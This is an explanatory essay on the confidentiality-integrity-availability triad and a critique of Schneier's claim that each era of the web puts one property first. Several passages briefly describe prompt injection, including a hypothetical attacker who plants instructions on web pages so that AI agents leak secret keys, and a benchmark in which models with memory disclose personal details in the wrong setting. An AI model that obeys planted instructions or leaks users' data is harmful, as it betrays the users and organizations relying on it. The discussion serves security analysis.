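# Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability in AI Systems, and Which Property Led in Each Era of the Web

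## Confidentiality, integrity and availability: the three properties and the systems they describe

Confidentiality, integrity and availability are the three properties that computer security aims to protect. Confidentiality means that a system discloses information only to people authorized to have it. Integrity, in its usual narrow sense, means that only authorized people change data and programs. Availability means that authorized users get timely and reliable access to a system and its data. Security practitioners call the three properties the CIA triad, after their initials. The division dates from the 1970s, when many people first began to share computers, and engineers now apply it to systems as varied as payroll software and AI models.

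### The properties in a hospital record

*Computers at Risk* (1991), a National Academies report on computer security in the United States, defines the three properties. Confidentiality is "controlling who gets to read information". Integrity is the assurance that people change information and programs only "in a specified and authorized manner". Availability is the assurance that "authorized users have continued access to information and resources". These definitions mean little without a security policy, which sets out who may do what. A hospital's policy might let any treating doctor read a patient's record, let only the prescribing doctor change the dose of a drug, and let the billing office see only the address.

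One such record lists a penicillin allergy, a daily dose of a blood thinner and a home address. If a clerk opens it out of curiosity and tells the patient's employer what is in it, the hospital has lost confidentiality, although every entry is still right and the doctors can still open the record. If an intruder deletes the allergy, the record has lost integrity even though no outsider has learned anything, and the next doctor may prescribe penicillin. If the database server fails on the night the patient arrives unconscious, the hospital has lost availability, because the record is still secret and accurate but nobody can reach it.

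Any of these losses can happen without an attacker. A misdirected email discloses a record, and a failing disk can corrupt it. The narrow definition of integrity does not cover mistakes by people authorized to change the data. If a nurse with authority to edit the record types 50 milligrams instead of 5, the data is wrong, but no unauthorized change has occurred. A wider definition, which also requires data to be correct, would count this as a failure of integrity.

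### Where the division came from

The best-known early statement of the idea is in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), where Saltzer and Schroeder divided security violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification of information and unauthorized denial of use. Release included "traffic analysis", in which an intruder sees only patterns of activity, such as which files someone opens and when, but can sometimes infer what the files contain. They described modification as a form of sabotage and noted that the saboteur need not be able to see the information he changes. Their examples of denial of use were crashing the system, disrupting its scheduling and firing a bullet into the computer.

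Saltzer and Schroeder used "unauthorized" to mean contrary to the wishes of whoever controls the information, so an intruder may be a legitimate user who has exceeded his authority. In their airline example, a reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the agent can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for a flight. The airline might keep that list from reservation agents so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. They also saw that it is hard to show that a system is secure, because the aim is to prevent all unauthorized use and a designer would have to show that he had anticipated every possible threat.

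They credited the three categories to security specialists, naming only James Anderson. Histories of the field often trace the triad to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), which he wrote for the US Air Force with a panel of experts.

The vocabulary took longer to settle than the idea. In the *Executive Guide to Computer Security* (1974), published by the National Bureau of Standards, the American standards agency now called NIST, data has "integrity" only if nobody has altered, disclosed or destroyed it, so a leak would count as a loss of integrity. Saltzer and Schroeder's list contained the three ideas but did not use these three names for them. The words appear together in the Bureau's *Audit and Evaluation of Computer Security* (1977), the proceedings of a workshop in Miami Beach that March. A group working on audit logs there defined computer security as the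 protection of data and resources from "accidental and deliberate threats to confidentiality, integrity, and availability". This was probably not the first use of the phrase, since the group did not explain the three terms, which suggests that auditors and security specialists already knew them.

Other lists of properties were in use even then. The foreword to the results of a follow-up workshop, published by the National Bureau of Standards (1980), listed accuracy, reliability, timeliness and confidentiality. Some popular accounts put the origin of the three properties later. The web page *modelo cid*, for example, dates confidentiality to 1976, integrity to 1987 and availability to 1988. Those may be reasonable dates for when each property became prominent, but the Miami Beach definition shows that they are not when the three terms were first used together.

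The label "CIA triad" came later. Saylor Academy's *Timeline of the History of Information Security* places it in a 1989 NASA security plan and notes that someone may have coined it as early as 1986. Another account credits Steven Lipner, a member of Anderson's panel, with coining it around 1986.

### Why military computing began with secrecy

Anderson's panel was working on a practical problem for the Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, partly to save money. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, explained that older machines had been easy to protect because they served one user at a time. Operators could run a secret job by itself and take whatever precautions it needed. On a shared machine, several users' programs and data were in memory together, and only the operating system kept them apart.

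That arrangement coped with accidents but not with a user who set out to defeat it. Many users had to write programs to do their work, which gave them the means to attack the operating system itself. Anderson reported that no known attempt by "tiger teams", groups that try to break into a system as a test, had failed. To avoid this risk, the Air Force could buy separate computers for separate jobs or clear every user to the level of the most secret file on the machine, but both options were expensive. Anderson thought a proper solution might cut the cost of running computers with classified data by 20 to 40 per cent.

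Secrecy also had a head start because the armed forces already had rules for it. Paper documents were labelled Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, people held matching clearances, and a computer could easily compare the two. The military had no comparable scale for how far to trust a document's contents. Anderson's research plan lists a study of data integrity and reliability under "miscellaneous research topics".

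Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began to put the military scheme on a mathematical footing, with precise definitions of "security" and "compromise". The model that grew out of their work is best known for two rules:

- **No reading up.** A user may not read a document classified above the user's own clearance. Someone cleared to Secret can read Secret and Confidential files but not Top Secret ones.
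- **No writing down.** A user may not write to a document classified below the level at which the user is working. Someone working at Secret cannot write to a Confidential file.

The ban on reading up is intuitive. The ban on writing down is less obvious. It is needed because a person with a clearance has presumably earned some trust, but the programs that person runs may not be trustworthy. A text editor with a hidden flaw or hidden instructions could copy a Secret file into an unclassified one without the user noticing.

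A little arithmetic shows what the rules achieve together. Number the levels from 0 for unclassified to 3 for Top Secret, and let *c* be the level at which a user is working. The user may read document A only if level(A) ≤ *c*, and may write to document B only if *c* ≤ level(B). Anything that passes from A to B through this user therefore satisfies level(A) ≤ *c* ≤ level(B). Information can stay at its own level or move up, and no chain of such steps, however long, brings it down. (The full model also has compartments, so that a person with a high clearance still sees only the subjects that the person's work requires.)

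The two rules protect only secrecy. They let a user with no clearance write to a Top Secret file, so he can ruin a document he cannot read. They also do not protect availability, since a machine that refuses every request obeys both. Kenneth Biba later reversed the rules to protect integrity.

The early emphasis influenced official standards. The 1985 edition of the Defense Department's criteria for evaluating secure computers focused on confidentiality. The Institute for Defense Analyses later drafted revisions for the National Security Agency to add the integrity of data and systems.

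### When the properties conflict

A measure that protects one property can damage another. For example, if a hospital encrypts its records, a thief who steals the disk cannot read them without the secret key. If the hospital loses the key, its own doctors cannot read the records either, so the records stay confidential but are no longer available for treating patients. A spare key in another building would have prevented this, but it would also have given the thief a second place to look. Criminals who use ransomware cause the same loss of availability on purpose by encrypting the victim's files and then offering to sell back the key.

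Extra copies improve availability but weaken confidentiality. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy of the hospital's database has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in any year and a separate 1 per cent chance of leaking, and that the copies are independent of each other. With three copies, the chance of losing them all is 0.01³, or one in a million. The chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent, roughly triple the risk with a single copy. Real copies are less independent, because one fault in the backup software can spoil all of them, so the gain in availability is usually smaller. Copies can also come to differ, and then someone has to work out which version of the patient's dose is right.

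Saltzer and Schroeder considered an owner who realizes that a file contains sensitive data while somebody else is using it. Letting that person finish may expose the data, but cutting off access at once may badly disrupt the work. Saltzer and Schroeder also described ADEPT, a system that tracked the classification of everything that went into a file and gave the output the highest of those classifications. Under this cautious approach, if a program reads one Secret document and then produces a harmless list of names, the list also becomes Secret, and colleagues without the clearance can no longer see it.

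Hospitals often handle this conflict with an emergency override. A doctor without standing permission to open a record may open it anyway after giving a reason, and the system logs the event for someone to review. Saltzer and Schroeder called this kind of condition a "prescript", a rule that a user must follow before gaining access, which leaves room for human judgment and discourages abuse. The hospital accepts some loss of confidentiality because a delay could kill someone. A military archive might well make the opposite choice, and the National Academies noted in 1991 that different applications may emphasize the three requirements differently.

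### Models, agents and tool calls

Most current AI systems rely on machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes more from examples than from rules a programmer wrote.

Training produces a model's behaviour. A model begins as a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which start out more or less random. Training software feeds it an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over a very large number of examples. After training on enough X-rays labelled by radiologists, the function gives useful answers on X-rays that were not among its training examples.

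Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model behaves. A large model has many billions of them. They are stored on disk as ordinary files, which a person with the right access can copy, change or delete.

A language model takes text that software has broken into short pieces, called tokens, and estimates how likely each possible token is to come next. To produce a reply, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers usually train the model further so that it follows instructions and can hold a conversation. The model receives a user's question and any attached documents as a single sequence of tokens.

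An agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. The tools are other programs, such as a web browser, a calendar or a database. Unlike a chatbot that answers once and stops, an agent receives the result of each step and uses it to produce the next, until the task is finished or something halts it.

A tool call is a single request within that loop. The model writes the name of a tool and its inputs in a fixed format, and ordinary software reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. If a receptionist asks an agent to move a patient's appointment, one call might look up the current booking, another might list the free times, and a third might write the new booking into the hospital's calendar. Because the model only produces text and the software carries out each call, the software's tools and permissions limit what the agent can do.

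## The claim that each era of the web puts one property first

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School, argues that the early web put availability first, today's web puts confidentiality first, and a coming web of AI agents and connected devices must put integrity first. He and Davi Ottenheimer, then his colleague at the software company Inrupt, made this argument in *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* (2025), published in *Communications of the ACM*, and again that August in *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* (2025), published in *IEEE Spectrum*. Both essays use "integrity" in the wider sense, which covers honest mistakes as well as tampering.

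### The four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Each era of the web has one leading security property.
2. In the 1990s and early 2000s, that property was availability.
3. On today's web, it is confidentiality.
4. AI agents and connected devices will make integrity the decisive property next.

For the second premise, Schneier and Ottenheimer point to the rush to put material online, when quantity mattered more than quality. For the third, they point to online shopping and social media, which filled the web with personal data that needed protection. For the fourth, they argue from what future systems will need in order to work at all. Cars that warn one another about ice are dangerous if the warnings are wrong. An agent that pays bills from a corrupted list of accounts will pay the wrong people, perhaps with no one supervising it.

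They offer little support for the first premise. The closest they come to an argument is the *Spectrum* essay's comparison with a house. A house must first exist, then it needs locks, and only then does the owner think about keeping its contents in good order. But the essay later compares the integrity of an AI system to solid foundations and well-built walls, which builders complete before they fit the locks. Similarly, a hospital needs its records to show the correct doses from the first day it keeps them.

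The fourth premise can hold without the other three. Evidence that availability was a low priority on the 1990s web would not make an agent that follows malicious instructions any safer, and one past change of emphasis would not prove that another is coming. The history is more useful for explaining why engineers are poorly prepared. In March 2026, Schneier told the RSA Conference, a large annual security industry meeting, that the field had neglected integrity for far too long, according to SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026).

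### What "leading" could mean

A property could lead an era in at least four ways. Builders might spend the most effort on it, attackers might break it most often, laws might require it, or its loss might do the most harm. Which property leads can depend on the measure, even within one hospital. In a given year, its technicians might spend most of their time keeping the servers running, while thieves mostly steal records and managers mostly worry about privacy law. The worst injury that year might come from an altered dose. Availability would then lead by effort, confidentiality by attacks and law, and integrity by harm.

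Schneier and Ottenheimer use different measures for different eras. They describe the 1990s by what builders did, but for today's web they also rely on what users need. In *AI and Trust* (2025), the text of an April 2025 talk, Schneier calls the current web the one "where your private data needs to remain private". This describes what ought to happen. In the same talk he calls surveillance and manipulation the internet's business models. Both can be true, since a company can guard its users' data against outsiders while exploiting it itself, but it is then harder to say that the company puts its users' privacy first.

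Schneier complains that builders neglect integrity, so it does not yet lead if the measure is their effort. His case for integrity rests more on attacks and harm. In *The Age of Integrity* (2025) he wrote that most attacks on AI systems are integrity attacks, though he gave no count. His examples were stickers on road signs that mislead self-driving cars, and prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in text it was only supposed to read. In *AI and Trust* he wrote that an attacker would want to manipulate an AI's output, or failing that to eavesdrop on the AI, or failing that to disrupt it. That order fits one of his examples, a foreign government trying to sway an AI adviser in a trade negotiation, but it fits an extortionist less well, since an extortionist may make money by disrupting the system.

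The count also depends on whether one classifies an attack by its method or by its damage. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025), Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan imagine an attacker who plants instructions on web pages so that AI agents will leak secret keys. The attacker corrupts what the agent reads, but the victim loses confidentiality. The *Spectrum* essay's list of integrity failures includes similar cases, such as a 2023 bug that showed ChatGPT users other people's conversations and the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and so made them unavailable. If every failure that begins with an error counts as a failure of integrity, then integrity probably led in the 1990s too, and the leading property did not change from one era to the next.

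Schneier and Ottenheimer also note that governments are writing AI rules about accurate data and verifiable claims, and they give this as a further but less central reason to care about integrity.

The argument is most consistent if the leading property in each era is the one whose absence most limits what people can do with the web. A shop needs a website before it can sell online, and customers will not enter card numbers on a site that leaks them. Similarly, organizations would refuse to let an agent spend money if strangers could redirect it. Schneier and Ottenheimer make a similar point when they predict that organizations will not trust AI with important tasks without assurances of integrity. But many organizations have not waited for those assurances. Raghavan and Schneier observed in October 2025 that AI was already in every technology product, with agents following, although prompt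 injection might be unsolvable in current language models.

### How the argument changed between 2016 and 2026

In an earlier version of the claim, integrity and availability rose in importance together. In *Integrity and Availability Threats* (2016), first published on CNN's website, Schneier wrote that the security industry had spent years trying to prevent data theft, and that connected devices would now make these two properties more urgent. Later versions also changed the dates. The abstract of one of his keynotes, on the RSA Conference website, assigns the properties to decades.

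| Version | Availability | Confidentiality | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier, January 2016 | A growing threat | The industry's concern "for years" | Integrity and availability |
| Schneier and Ottenheimer, March 2025 | The web of the 1990s and early 2000s | Today's web | Integrity |
| Schneier, *The Age of Integrity*, 2025 | The design of the internet in the 1960s | "More recently" | Integrity |
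| Raghavan and Schneier, October 2025 | Already addressed | Already addressed | Integrity |
| RSA Conference abstract | The 1990s | The 2000s and 2010s | Integrity, starting now |

The largest change in the forecast is that it no longer includes availability. In 2016 Schneier wrote that someone who eavesdrops on a smart door lock can learn who is at home, but someone who hacks it can let in a burglar or lock the owner out, which is a loss of availability. He also imagined an attacker disabling a network of driverless cars so that none would start. By 2025 he and Ottenheimer wrote that people take availability for granted, at least for important websites. They did not explain why the danger to locks and cars had receded, and it is hard to see why it would have.

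The disagreement between the 1960s and the 1990s comes partly from two uses of the word "available". Schneier traces to the 1960s the question of whether engineers can build a reliable network out of unreliable parts. This is availability in the security sense, because users keep their access when something breaks. The *Communications* essay uses the word for the 1990s mainly in its everyday sense of putting information where people can find it. A company that posted its catalogue in 1996 on a server that crashed every afternoon had made it available in the everyday sense but had poor availability in the security sense. The essay's discussion of uptime, and of how intolerable outages have become, is about the present. A Japanese blogger responding to Schneier in *Integrity が問われる時代* (2025), on the site text.baldanders.info, put the growing importance of availability in the Web 2.0 period and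 after, which is close to the reverse of Schneier's order.

The sources also date the eras differently. The *Communications* essay assigns the early 2000s to availability, while the RSA Conference abstract assigns them to confidentiality. The abstract also places the present in the age of integrity, but in March 2026 SC Media quoted Schneier as saying that the confidentiality era is "the one we're in right now". Eras can overlap, but if the dates can move by a decade without affecting the conclusion, they don't support it much.

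Raghavan and Schneier shifted the focus from what people prioritized to what engineers have learned to do. They argue that replication and decentralization dealt with availability and authenticated encryption dealt with confidentiality, leaving integrity as the remaining problem. This argument does not depend on dividing the web into eras. However, it understates past work on integrity in the narrow sense, because authenticated encryption also reveals whether anyone has changed a message. Two months later, in *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (2025), Schneier was more cautious and described confidentiality as still in progress.

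Most recently, Schneier's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) brought integrity closer to privacy by drawing attention to CIMemories, a benchmark that tests whether AI models with a memory of past conversations reveal personal details in the wrong setting. Contextual integrity means that information flows only where the norms of the situation allow. A model might need a user's medical history to help with an insurance claim, but should leave it out of a letter to a landlord. GPT-5's rate of inappropriate disclosure rose from 0.1 per cent after one task to 9.6 per cent after forty. Repeating the same prompt five times raised it to 25.1 per cent. The triad would class these as failures of confidentiality, so if integrity includes contextual integrity, the third era would include much of the second.

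### What "Web 3.0" means here

Web 1.0 is an informal label for a web that people mostly read, and Web 2.0 for one to which they also contribute. Schneier and Ottenheimer use Web 3.0 for a distributed, decentralized and "intelligent" web that does not yet fully exist. Their examples include AI agents and two open protocols, Solid and ActivityPub. Solid, started by the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, lets people keep their data in a personal store and give each application permission to read or change parts of it. ActivityPub lets independently run social networks exchange posts. Mastodon uses it, so people on different Mastodon servers can follow each other without joining the same company's platform.

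Other people had already used the label for the semantic web, a plan to publish data in forms that software could interpret, so that a program could tell who performed surgery on whom. Machine-readable meaning is also one of the features of the new web in the *Spectrum* essay. The later "web3" was built around blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly, and the digital tokens recorded on them. Schneier and Ottenheimer do not rely on either.

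Readers of Schneier's blog noticed the reuse of the name. One, signing as Staffan, asked whether this was the third attempt to create a "Web 3" and thought the authors were attaching Solid to the popularity of AI, much as web3's promoters had attached blockchains to gaming. In a comment on *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (2025), the blog's copy of the *Spectrum* essay, Tobias Maassen wrote that Web 3.0 already meant cryptocurrency and AI would have to be Web 4.0.

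The label's flaws do not refute the argument, but the label combines two separate forecasts. The first is that agents and connected devices will spread, which is already happening. The second is that control over data will pass from large platforms to individuals. The first could come true without the second, because the most widely used agents run on the servers of a few large companies.

### The authors' work for Inrupt

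Schneier and Ottenheimer had a professional interest in the second forecast because both worked at Inrupt, a company co-founded by Berners-Lee that sells products that implement Solid. Schneier was its chief of security architecture and Ottenheimer was its vice-president of trust and digital ethics. In *Data Integrity* (2025), Inrupt summarized the *Communications* essay a month after it appeared and presented its own "Agentic Wallets" as a way to meet the need. Inrupt used Schneier's December essay in the same way in *Why Consumer AI Needs a Data Integrity Foundation* (2026), which promises businesses a competitive advantage and ends by inviting readers to contact the sales team.

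Schneier has been open about the connection. He named Inrupt in the December essay, and in *Privacy for Agentic AI* (2025) he explained that he had joined because he thought Solid could do for personal data what HTML, the language of web pages, did for published information. A reader of the *Spectrum* essay still called it an advertisement. That seems unfair as a criticism of the essay's concern about integrity, which Schneier had raised in 2016, before Inrupt existed. The affiliation is a better reason for caution about his further claim that AI agents need decentralized data, which he makes without qualification in *Privacy for Agentic AI*.

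### Whether integrity needs decentralization

The *Spectrum* essay links the two through ownership. Schneier and Ottenheimer argue that nobody on large platforms feels responsible for the quality of the information that circulates, whereas people who own their data will look after it as homeowners look after a house. The argument has some merit, because a patient is well placed to notice that her record lists an allergy she does not have. If she controlled the record, she could correct it once instead of pursuing every company with a copy.

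But data is not accurate just because its owner controls it. In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, Schneier considers someone who uses a personal data store to negotiate a bank loan. The borrower may have a reason to overstate her income, so the bank will want proof. Her employer could provide it by digitally signing her payslip, which would let anyone check whether the figures had been altered. The signature works equally well whether the payslip is in her own store or in the employer's database.

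Ownership also does little to control what an agent reads. A personal email store contains whatever strangers have sent, including any hidden instructions. Mark Thompson, a reader of the December essay, pointed out that if the agent fetches the data, the system may still rely on an AI model to keep users' permissions separate.

Decentralization depends on strong integrity more clearly than the reverse. On a single company's platform, the operator can vouch for the data. When thousands of independent servers exchange data, no operator can vouch for all of it, so each participant needs a way to check what arrives. But a centralized web may need strong integrity too. In *The Age of Integrity*, Schneier lists cloud computing, which usually means renting machines from a large provider, among the systems that depend on integrity. The remedies that SC Media reported from his 2026 talk, such as authenticating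 sources and separating content from commands, would also work on one company's servers.

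## How well the web's first two eras fit the claim

Schneier and Ottenheimer's first two eras are in the past, so historical evidence can support or contradict the claim about them. Builders, attackers and lawmakers all left evidence of which property mattered to them, and that evidence sometimes conflicts.

### Keeping sites running in the 1990s

The internet's first famous security failure was mainly a loss of availability, and it happened before the web existed. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It entered machines through flaws in common network programs and by guessing passwords. It checked each machine for an existing copy, but one time in seven it stayed even if it found one, so that administrators could not keep it out by faking a copy. This happened so often that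 copies piled up until the machines were too slow to use. A common estimate is that the worm reached about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time.

The worm did not destroy files or steal secrets. Some sites disconnected from the network to escape it, and so did not receive the emails explaining how to remove it. The US Defense Department responded by funding an emergency coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

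As the web grew in the 1990s, a surge of visitors could do as much damage to a site as an attack. Sites often ran on a few machines, and a mention on the evening news could bring more visitors than those machines could serve. Faults in a site's own systems were just as damaging. In June 1999, the auction site eBay was down for about 22 hours and refunded millions of dollars in fees to its sellers.

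Engineers responded with replication, keeping the same pages on several servers so that the others could take over if one failed. Content delivery networks extended this around the world. Akamai, which a group from MIT founded in 1998, kept copies of its customers' pictures and pages on servers near the readers. When a reader's browser looked up the address of a picture, Akamai's software returned the address of a nearby server that had a copy and was not too busy. If that server failed, later lookups returned a different address. A site that sent 95 per cent of its requests to such copies could handle about twenty times as many requests as its own servers could alone.

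Copying pages widely worked best for those that looked the same to everyone, such as news stories and catalogues. These pages held no secrets, so copying them didn't compromise confidentiality. Much of the early web was pages like these, which is the best reason to think that availability came first for the people who built it.

Attackers also targeted availability. In September 1996 an attacker disrupted Panix, an internet provider in New York, for days. A computer that opens a connection normally sends a greeting, waits for a reply and then confirms. The attacker sent a stream of greetings from false addresses and never confirmed any. Panix's servers reserved a place for each one and ran out of room for real customers.

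In February 2000 Michael Calce, a 15-year-old from Montreal, used hijacked computers to flood Yahoo, eBay, Amazon, CNN and other large sites with traffic. Yahoo, then one of the most visited sites in the world, was unreachable for about three hours. This kind of attack, called a distributed denial-of-service attack, is hard to block because the traffic comes from many machines at once and none stands out. President Clinton met industry leaders and security experts at the White House later that month. In October 2002 attackers flooded the 13 root name servers, which sit at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. The servers' operators then placed copies in many more locations.

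In a January 2002 memo, Bill Gates asked Microsoft staff to make the company's products trustworthy, and he listed availability ahead of security and privacy. But he also told them to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted. Presumably they had been choosing the features, which would mean that new features had come before all three properties.

### Payments and the fight over encryption

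Online shops had a different problem from publishers. Data crosses the internet through many machines that belong to strangers, and any of them can read an unprotected message. Netscape, the leading browser company of the time, designed the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) in 1994 so that customers could safely send their card numbers. It works roughly as follows:

1. The shop's server sends the browser a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a particular encryption key belongs to that site.
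2. The browser checks the authority's digital signature against a built-in list of authorities it trusts.
3. The browser and the server agree on a secret key for the visit.
4. They encrypt each message with that key and attach a short code computed from its contents. Anyone who alters the message without knowing the key cannot produce a matching code.

The fourth step protects integrity as well as confidentiality. Without it, a thief who could not read an order might still corrupt it.

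Schneier and Ottenheimer describe SSL certificates as a "banking luxury" that later became a baseline expectation. That is a fair description for most sites in the 1990s, which had none, but any shop that wanted customers to trust it with a card number needed one. Criminals were already after those numbers. In January 2000, a month before the attack on Yahoo, an extortionist published thousands of card numbers from the music shop CD Universe after it refused to pay.

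Encryption was also the subject of one of the decade's main political disputes about technology. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, so Netscape made one version of its browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else. There are 2⁴⁰ possible 40-bit keys, or about 1.1 trillion. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, took eight days to find one by trying keys on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. There are 2⁸⁸ times as many 128-bit keys, so the same machines would have needed far longer than the age of the universe to find one.

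In 1993 the government also proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while officials kept a copy of every key. Prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann for three years because PGP, his program for encrypting email, had spread abroad. The government lifted most of the export limits in January 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported the weakened "export" keys and that an attacker could trick browsers into accepting them.

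Schneier and Ottenheimer wrote that the rush to make information available "overshadowed other concerns". That does not fit well with the 1990s arguments over who could keep information secret, or with the decade's best-known data laws. The European Union's Data Protection Directive (1995) and American laws on medical records (1996), children's data (1998) and bank customers' data (1999) all dealt with personal information, and no law of similar prominence required websites to stay up.

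The first era therefore fits the claim only in part. Availability probably took more of builders' effort, although few companies recorded their spending in a way that would settle the question. The attacks were mixed, with vandals and thieves active alongside people who flooded servers. In 1996, intruders replaced the US Justice Department's home page with their own. The laws mostly favoured confidentiality. If the leading property is the one whose absence most limits what people can do with the web, the answer depends on what they were doing. A newspaper needed a server that stayed up, while a shop also needed SSL before it took card numbers.

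### Breach laws and encrypted traffic

Confidentiality has a stronger claim to the years since about 2005, because builders and lawmakers were both working on it.

California's breach-notification law, which took effect in July 2003, requires businesses and state agencies to tell Californians when an unauthorized person obtains certain unencrypted information about them, such as a name together with a Social Security number. The year before, an intruder had gained access to the payroll records of about 265,000 state employees, who did not hear about it for weeks. In 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that it had sold personal records to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. It first notified about 35,000 people in California, the only state that required notice, and after a public outcry it notified about 110,000 people elsewhere. By 2018, every American state had a similar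 law.

These laws gave companies a reason to encrypt data, because a company that lost only encrypted records usually did not have to tell anyone. The laws also made losses of confidentiality more visible than other failures. A shop had to write to its customers if a thief copied their details, but not if a fault scrambled its stock records or kept its website down for a day. Some of the apparent rise in data theft after 2005 therefore came from increased reporting.

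Builders were slower to encrypt ordinary browsing. Until about 2010, many sites used HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic using SSL or its successor TLS, only for the login page. After login, the browser identified its user by sending a small file called a cookie with each request, often without encryption. In October 2010, the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a browser add-on that let anyone on a shared wireless network, such as a café's, copy other users' cookies and take over their accounts.

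The larger push came after June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. That October the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA and its British counterpart were copying data from the private links between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's. Both companies began encrypting those links. In 2014 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, declared pervasive monitoring an attack that engineers should design against. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, began offering free certificates to the public in late 2015. By its figures, the share of page loads using HTTPS rose from 58 per cent in June 2017 to 81 per cent in February 2020.

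This also greatly improved integrity. In March 2015, equipment in China intercepted unencrypted traffic on its way to Baidu, a Chinese search company, and sent back a malicious script in place of the expected one. The script made visitors' browsers flood GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The attackers used a failure of integrity to cause a loss of availability, and HTTPS would have made the attack much harder.

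The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force across the EU since May 2018, is the best-known law of the period. Companies that break its central rules risk fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law is good evidence that lawmakers cared about privacy, but weaker evidence that they put confidentiality ahead of the other two properties. It defines a personal data breach to include the destruction, loss or alteration of data as well as its disclosure. A hospital that loses its only copy of patients' records in a fire has therefore suffered a breach, even if no outsider has read them. The regulation also requires organizations to protect the confidentiality, integrity, availability and resilience of their systems. May 2018 was also the deadline for EU countries to adopt national rules on keeping essential services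 such as power and healthcare running.

In July 2016, Schneier wrote in *Real-World Security and the Internet of Things*, on Schneier on Security, that internet threats had so far "largely been about confidentiality". His examples included the theft of data about 83 million customer accounts from JPMorgan Chase and of tens of thousands of internal documents from Sony. The Sony attack also involved availability, because the attackers wiped many of the company's computers. The essay also quotes a 2015 assessment by the US Director of National Intelligence that most public discussion had focused on confidentiality and availability.

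Data breaches have become more expensive for companies. Schneier cited a survey that put the average cost of a breach at $3.8 million. IBM's 2026 study of 602 organizations put it at $6 million worldwide and $11.5 million in the United States, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. The American figure rose partly because of higher regulatory fines. Legal priorities and harm are therefore not independent measures, since a law that punishes the loss of one property also makes that loss more expensive.

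### Ransomware and record floods of traffic

Ransomware is the strongest counterexample to the claim that confidentiality dominates today's web. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's hospital trusts, which cancelled thousands of appointments. The main problem for patients was that doctors could not open their records, which is a loss of availability rather than confidentiality.

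From late 2019, ransomware gangs increasingly copied a victim's files before encrypting them and threatened to publish the copies if the victim refused to pay. A company with good backups could restore its systems but could not undo the theft. A typical attack now damages integrity by installing unauthorized software, confidentiality by stealing data, and availability by making the original data unusable.

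Disruption is still a large part of their leverage. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study that draws on nearly a hundred organizations, found that 69 per cent of ransomware victims did not pay in 2025, up from 65 per cent a year earlier. Refusals also rose among victims whose files the attackers had encrypted. The median payment fell from $150,000 to $139,875. Verizon's analysts think this helps explain why attackers now try to disrupt businesses as severely as they can. One such attack, on the British retailer Marks & Spencer in April 2025, disrupted online sales, stock tracking and refrigerator monitoring for weeks, and cost an estimated £300 million.

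Denial-of-service attacks have also grown. Yahoo estimated that the attack on it in February 2000 reached about 1 gigabit per second. GitHub withstood an attack of 1.35 terabits per second in 2018, and in late 2025 the network company Cloudflare reported blocking one of 31.4 terabits per second, roughly 30,000 times the size of the attack on Yahoo. In Verizon's data, the largest attacks nearly tripled in one year. The median attack in recent years, at 4 to 6 gigabits per second, would have been more than enough to take Yahoo down in 2000.

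Yet these floods rarely take large websites down for hours. Schneier and Ottenheimer are right that users take the availability of important sites for granted, which they can do because engineers have kept adding capacity and filters, not because attackers have lost interest. Mistakes are harder to prevent, and Verizon notes that many of the year's most newsworthy outages were accidents.

### Forged certificates and a corrupted update

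One of the most serious security failures of the era in which confidentiality supposedly led began with a failure of integrity. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. Someone used the Google certificate to impersonate Google to people in Iran, which made it possible to read their Gmail. About 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all Iranian, were exposed. The encryption worked, but users' browsers had set up the encrypted connection with an impostor. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and the company was bankrupt by the end of September.

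Any of the hundreds of organizations able to issue certificates could have made the same mistake, and a site's owner had no reliable way to find out. Engineers at Google therefore designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of certificates. A log's operator computes a short fingerprint of each certificate, combines the fingerprints in pairs to make new ones, and repeats this until a single fingerprint covers the whole log. Changing or removing any certificate would change the final fingerprint. To prove that a certificate is in a log of a billion, the operator needs only about 30 fingerprints, because 2³⁰ is about a billion. Google's Chrome browser has required new certificates to appear in such logs since 2018. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested, although the logs do not prevent false certificates from being issued.

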